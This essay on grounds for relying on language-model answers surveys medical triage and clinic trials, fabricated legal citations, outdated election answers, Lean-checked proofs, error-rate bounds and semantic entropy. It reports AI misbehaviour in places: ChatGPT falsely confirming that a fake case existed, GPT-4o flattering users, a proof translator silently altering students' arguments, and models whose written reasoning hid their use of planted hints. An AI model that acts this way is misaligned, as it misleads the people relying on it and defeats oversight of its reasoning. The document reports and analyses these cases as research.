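The transcripts show two points at which the models' knowledge failed to reach participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. The larger loss came later, when about half of the people who had received a relevant suggestion didn't include one in their answer. A model typically suggested two or three conditions, only a third of which were right, and participants were hardly better than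 chance at telling which.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which favours long answers. An answer counted as correct if it contained any condition on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms either more or less carefully.

A breakdown between person and system explains most, but not all, of this result. Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time. Two participants sent very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The trial took place in 2024, so newer models may well do better, but predicting whether they would requires testing them with people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play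 the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

Later studies have also found that models have more trouble before the facts of a case are complete. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 cases, with information revealed in stages. Technology Networks reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. But the models were poor at listing the possible diagnoses a doctor would use to decide what to test. Knowing what to find out next seems closer to understanding a case than naming the disease at the end.

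*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and a written-up case the "preformulation gap". It cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. When relatives in the test cases played down the symptoms, the product was much more likely to change its recommendation in borderline cases, usually to a less urgent one. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the evaluation's exam-style format affected the failure rate. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in its researchers' region, so they tested other models and can't say how the product itself would respond to ordinary messages.

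### Results from clinics

People with medical training may do better with the same kind of help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, nobody without a model gave the correct diagnosis. Medical students can probably tell which symptoms to mention and recognise a sensible suggestion, which many of the Oxford participants could not do.

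Some of the best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and seldom have a doctor to consult. In 2024 the clinics added a GPT-4o tool that comments on a clinician's notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used the tool.

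The physicians found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4% of the tool's responses. In some cases, the tool lacked local knowledge. It read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision", when the clinicians meant "fair general condition", and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The physicians judged 7.8% of the responses to contain potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable drug.

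The clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns in 37% of cases, so the tool's error rate of 7.8% would be a bad reason to switch it off without considering what would happen in its absence. The two rates don't show that the tool is five times safer than a clinician, because the clinicians had to examine the patients, while the tool only had to comment on their notes.

The clinicians did not filter out the bad advice well. They changed their notes because of the tool in 38% of all consultations, but adopted at least part of 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%). The tool also led them to remove a risk in 118 consultations. Follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient. Harmful advice may be easier to act on, because adding a drug takes less effort than examining someone again. Even so, these figures give little support to the hope that a trained person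 will catch most of a model's mistakes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of a newer version in the same clinics. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

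Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the experts judged written notes, and a language model can make notes read better without improving patients' health.

This time, the clinicians' main mistake was disregarding good advice. The tool raised a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or dangerous. Experts considered its advice mostly or definitely safe in 918 of 1,000 such alerts and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. A better model would help little here unless clinicians acted on its alerts.

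Google has also tested its medical chatbot AMIE on real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study didn't compare AMIE with another way of taking a history, so it can't show whether a nurse with a questionnaire would have done as well.

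### Citations to cases that never existed

The clearest example of form without reference comes from law. American lawyers cite a case by the parties' names, the volume and page in a series of law reports, the court and the year. ChatGPT made up the citation "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which has all of these in the right order, for a case that does not exist.

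A model can learn the form of a citation from thousands of real ones because the form hardly varies. But the pairing of names and numbers is as arbitrary as people's birthdays, so a model can't work out a citation it doesn't remember, and it has usually learned to guess. The theory that a model's words inherit their reference from human use can't give an invented case a referent. No chain of speakers leads from "Varghese" back to a court's decision, as one does from "Peano" back to Peano, because there was no decision to talk about.

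The invented case, Varghese, appeared in a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it had replied that it was. In 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers over the invented case and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *Mata* was the first prominent case of its kind.

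ChatGPT lacked a piece of information and guessed. This isn't clear evidence that it misunderstood what a citation is, since models can explain that a citation must refer to a real decision. Explaining a rule and then breaking it resembles potemkin understanding, but a person with a false memory of a case would make the same mistake. The lawyers' part in the failure is easier to judge, because they would have found the error if they had looked up the case in a legal database.

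Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such material. At the end of 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the count had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, who often can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a case.

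We can't tell from these figures whether models are inventing more cases or fewer, because many more people now use AI for legal work and judges have learned to look for fake citations. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before filing, so we can't calculate an error rate from its count.

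### Real cases, wrong law

Legal publishers have tried to prevent hallucinations by connecting models to their databases, so that a program finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer based on them. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading research tools of this kind and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, a result that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. This suggests that missing information is not the whole problem, since access to the documents would then have nearly eliminated the errors.

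Magesh's group counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Many of the errors involved real documents. A tool might cite a genuine case for a rule that the court rejected, or mistake one side's argument for the court's decision. These errors are better evidence of poor understanding than invented citations, because the model had the text and still got its meaning wrong. They aren't conclusive, since the search may have returned the wrong passage. The group tested the tools in 2024 and didn't give the same questions to human researchers, who also misread cases.

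A misdescribed case is also harder to catch than a fabricated one. Anyone can check whether a case exists by typing its citation into a free database, but checking what it decided requires reading it and understanding the law. Charlotin's database records the two kinds of error separately. For one Pennsylvania case from May 2026, it lists one fabricated decision and two misrepresented ones.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. This made the errors harder to find, because readers no longer had exact quotations to search for.

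Courts hold the lawyer responsible in either case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in legal costs for relying on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings (what courts decided). UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

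On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal whose brief cited two cases that didn't exist. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough and couldn't explain where the citations had come from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It said that lawyers have to verify their citations whether or not they use AI. A private tracker of AI failures listed the case as an AI incident, but the court didn't decide where the fake cases came from, so the ruling isn't evidence about a model's understanding.

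### Out-of-date voting rules

A model can also understand a question and still answer it with outdated facts. Before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the tools' October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

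States United's *AI and Elections* points out that voting rules differ between states and counties and change with each election, so old information is a likely cause of the errors. It can't be the only cause, because the current rules were public, yet Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. Some of the systems must have been better at finding those rules, or at recognising when their information was old. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, while the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

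Anchor Change reports that OpenAI has arranged for ChatGPT to get voting information from Democracy Works, which provides details of registration, deadlines and polling places. If the errors come from old information, this should remove most of them without improving the model's understanding of elections.

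## Grounds for relying on an answer when understanding is in doubt

A voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close can rely on the answer without deciding whether the chatbot understands elections, if she checks the hours on the county's website or knows that the chatbot is nearly always right about such things. People rely on calculators and thermometers for similar reasons. With a language model, each reason applies to only some answers.

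### What a checked proof leaves to check

The strongest case is a mathematical proof written in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how this lets mathematicians build on a result wherever it was published. The physicists who ignored an unknown author in an unknown journal could not check the work this way.

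The kernel can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Running several independently written kernels makes such bugs less dangerous. But no kernel can check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted proved, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

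Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is worse, because the proof can then pass Lean's check even though the theorem is misstated.

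An AI system called Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem number 124 in November 2025. In a discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Even a perfect translation of Erdős's statement into Lean would have lacked that hypothesis.

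Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often the translation itself goes wrong. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, turned 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of them as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a test of meaning by two language models. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the statements that passed only Lean's check contained real errors. Letting the agent revise its work in response to Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of well-formed statements, but nearly half of the increase consisted of statements that failed the test of meaning.

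Newer models do much better. Among 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that one judge had rejected, a review found only four real errors. (Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, which may have flattered it a little.)

A translator can also cause trouble by fixing mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. It had often silently repaired a small mistake, such as a missing matrix transpose, because the step wouldn't compile otherwise. Lean might then approve an argument the student didn't make.

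In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) test a translation by working out what it implies and what implies it, then comparing both with what the original sentence should imply. Much like Piantadosi and Hill, they treat meaning as a matter of conceptual role. The method caught 89.6% of altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of good ones. But it relies on a language model to interpret the original sentence, so it could miss a mistake in that interpretation.

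For large results, confirming that the formal statement is the intended one takes substantial work. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The Lean proof about exotic spheres covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the papers go on to infinitely many.

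When a proof assistant has checked a formal proof, a person still has to read the statement it proves, but that is far less work than checking a long proof. Most other answers are harder to judge without examining the work behind them. Someone can run a program or look up a citation, but no comparable software can verify a diagnosis.

### Three hundred answers without an error

If nobody can check each answer, a good record on earlier ones may be a reason to rely on the next. Suppose a model is wrong with probability p on each case. The chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the largest error rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence satisfies

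$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05$$

A model that made no mistakes in 300 trials could still be wrong about once in a hundred cases. After n trials without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that errors are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flawless trials.

The calculation assumes that later cases come from the same mix as the tested ones. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of routine cases wrong and 20% of unusual ones. If 2% of the test cases are unusual, its overall error rate is about 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials. If the same model is then used in a clinic where 30% of cases are unusual, its error rate rises to about 6%. This is distribution shift, and a larger test with the original mix of cases wouldn't reveal it. A test record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. GPT-4o, for example,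 suddenly began flattering users after an update.

Published successes don't show how often AI systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because companies rarely disclose how many problems their models tried. They gave five AI systems the same set of open problems, with $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A 3% success rate is useful only because Lean, a proof checker, checks every proof.

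### Agreement among repeated answers

A record gives one error rate for many answers, but a user would like to know which of them to doubt. One way to find out is to ask the same question several times. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford developed a well-known version of this in 2024. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer, and then compute the semantic entropy

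$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. Ten answers that all mean Canberra have an entropy of zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, counted equally, have an entropy of log 3, or about 1.1.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69. The method works because a model that makes up an answer tends to give a different one each time.

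Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If training has taught a model that Australia's capital is Sydney, ten answers of "Sydney" have an entropy of zero. The method also raises false alarms when a question has several good answers. In 2025, Dang Nguyen and colleagues addressed a smaller problem by replacing the all-or-nothing groups with a measure of how similar the answers are, which suits longer replies that partly agree. Nakkiran and colleagues found a more basic problem the same year: instruction tuning by reinforcement learning disrupts the match between agreement and accuracy, and nearly everyone uses tuned models.

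A second model may not catch the errors that the first makes consistently, because two models that learned from the same web pages may well share the same misconceptions. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The researchers warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation, because language models' errors are correlated.

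Some researchers look for signs of error in the model's internal activity. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids generating ten. Such a probe misses consistent errors for the same reason semantic entropy does. A probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong might catch some of them, but it can learn a quirk of its training examples, as happened with the truth probes that failed on negated sentences. People therefore need evidence that a probe's warnings are accurate on cases like the ones where they will use it.

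### Reasons given and reasons used

An explanation from a language model could give a reader grounds for relying on its answer in two ways. It might be an argument that the reader can check, in which case it doesn't matter how the model got the answer. Or it might be a report of how the model got the answer, which is useful only if it is accurate. When Claude explained an addition by saying it had carried the 1, the arithmetic was sound, but circuit tracing showed that Claude had not computed the sum that way.

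In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument with no mention that the model had picked up the answer from the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same year that it is harder for a model to falsify its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. On easy questions, the written reasoning may contribute little to the answer.

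Chacón Sartori's model chose good program settings, but measurements often contradicted its reasons. He argues that understanding requires acting because of a correct explanation, not just acting well and having one. He contrasts such a model with a craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but can't explain why. Because the craftsman offers no explanation, he doesn't mislead anyone with a false one.

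However, his experiments checked whether an explanation correctly predicted what would happen to the program, not whether it led the model to its choice. A direct test of that would be to alter the explanation partway through and see whether the choice changed. When he let models reason for longer, the rate of mismatches between success and explanation fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs ran no faster. He also grants that two tasks show only that such mismatches are possible, not how common they are.

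A user should check any document, calculation or test result that an explanation names, because the explanation's coherence alone gives almost no reason to believe the answer.

### Relying and trusting

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. By contrast, a doctor who gives a patient careless advice betrays the patient's trust.

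*We Dislike LLM Output, Not Because of Comprehension* (2026), a blog post, argues that understanding a concept means having a standing among other people, making commitments and answering for them. On this view, a language model lacks that standing because it has nothing at stake, so nobody can hold it to account as they would a colleague. The usual alternative is to treat the model as an instrument and hold its operator responsible, but the operator can't inspect billions of weights as an engineer inspects a bridge. The post suggests following the example of medicine, which uses many drugs that nobody fully understands. Researchers analyze these drugs as far as they can, regulators require trials, and companies and doctors bear the liability.

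The opposing view is that people can rely on a tool without expecting it to stand by its answers, as they do with a thermometer. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most where AI systems serve as human tools, though they think an AI therapist or companion may need more than that.

Accountability gives some indirect evidence about an answer. Courts hold lawyers responsible for invented citations, which gives lawyers a reason to check that the cases they cite exist. If they don't check, the client can blame them but still has a bad brief. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer should therefore ask who is responsible for it and whether that person had the time and knowledge to check it.

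### Bender's criteria

In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) proposed conditions for using synthetic text. Either only the form of the language must matter, or someone must be able to check the content thoroughly and efficiently. The text's fluency must not mislead anyone, people must be able to filter out bias, originality must not be required, and private data must stay protected. She also wanted developers to use fair labour and no stolen data. For safe use, she added clear documentation, testing for the intended purpose, a version that does not change without notice, a label on the text, and a person or organisation accountable for it.

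The conditions rule out many uses of synthetic text. Bender thought a doctor could verify a generated description of test results but wouldn't have time to. She thought patients couldn't verify a chatbot's answers to medical questions, but could use a chatbot to search a database of vetted information. She was unsure whether doctors would have time to check transcripts and discharge summaries. She concluded that synthetic text is almost never useful where the stakes are high.

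Bender denies that models understand, but none of her conditions requires them to, so it is no objection to her that medicine would lose many useful instruments if it insisted on understanding. A better objection is that she requires each answer to be checked even where a good record might be enough. She does ask for testing, but in addition to these checks. Doctors can't verify how a drug will act in the patient in front of them, and they prescribe it because of trials in similar patients. The Nairobi trials began such a record, which might eventually justify using a tool whose individual comments nobody has time to verify.

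### A guideline search and a night-time inbox

Suppose a hospital is considering a language model for searching its own guidelines. A doctor types a question, the model points to a page, and the doctor reads the page. If the model picks the wrong page one time in 20, and the doctor notices and loses two minutes, 10,000 searches waste about 17 hours. If each correct page saves three minutes, the correct pages save 475 hours. A mediocre model is good enough here because the doctor relies on the guidelines and not on the model. The main danger is a page that looks right but isn't, such as one that gives the adult dose when the patient is a child. The hospital could reduce this danger by showing the age group at the top of every page.

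In the second job, the model reads messages that patients send at night and tells them whether they can wait until morning. The patients can't check the answer, and a mistake could kill someone. Suppose the model made no errors on 300 test messages. If 2% of messages are emergencies, only about six of the 300 were, and getting six out of six right is compatible with missing up to 39% of emergencies. Among 10,000 messages, the model could wrongly tell nearly 80 people to wait. To lower that upper limit from 39% to 1%, the hospital would need to test the model on about 300 emergencies without a miss.

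The hospital should also consider that if nobody now reads the messages until morning, all 200 emergencies already wait. It could let the model wake the nurse on call but never tell a patient that it's safe to wait. Patients whose messages don't trigger a call would get a fixed reply saying that no one has read their message yet and giving a number to ring if they feel worse. Patients whose emergencies the model missed would then be no worse off than they are today, and the only harm from a false alarm would be waking the nurse unnecessarily.
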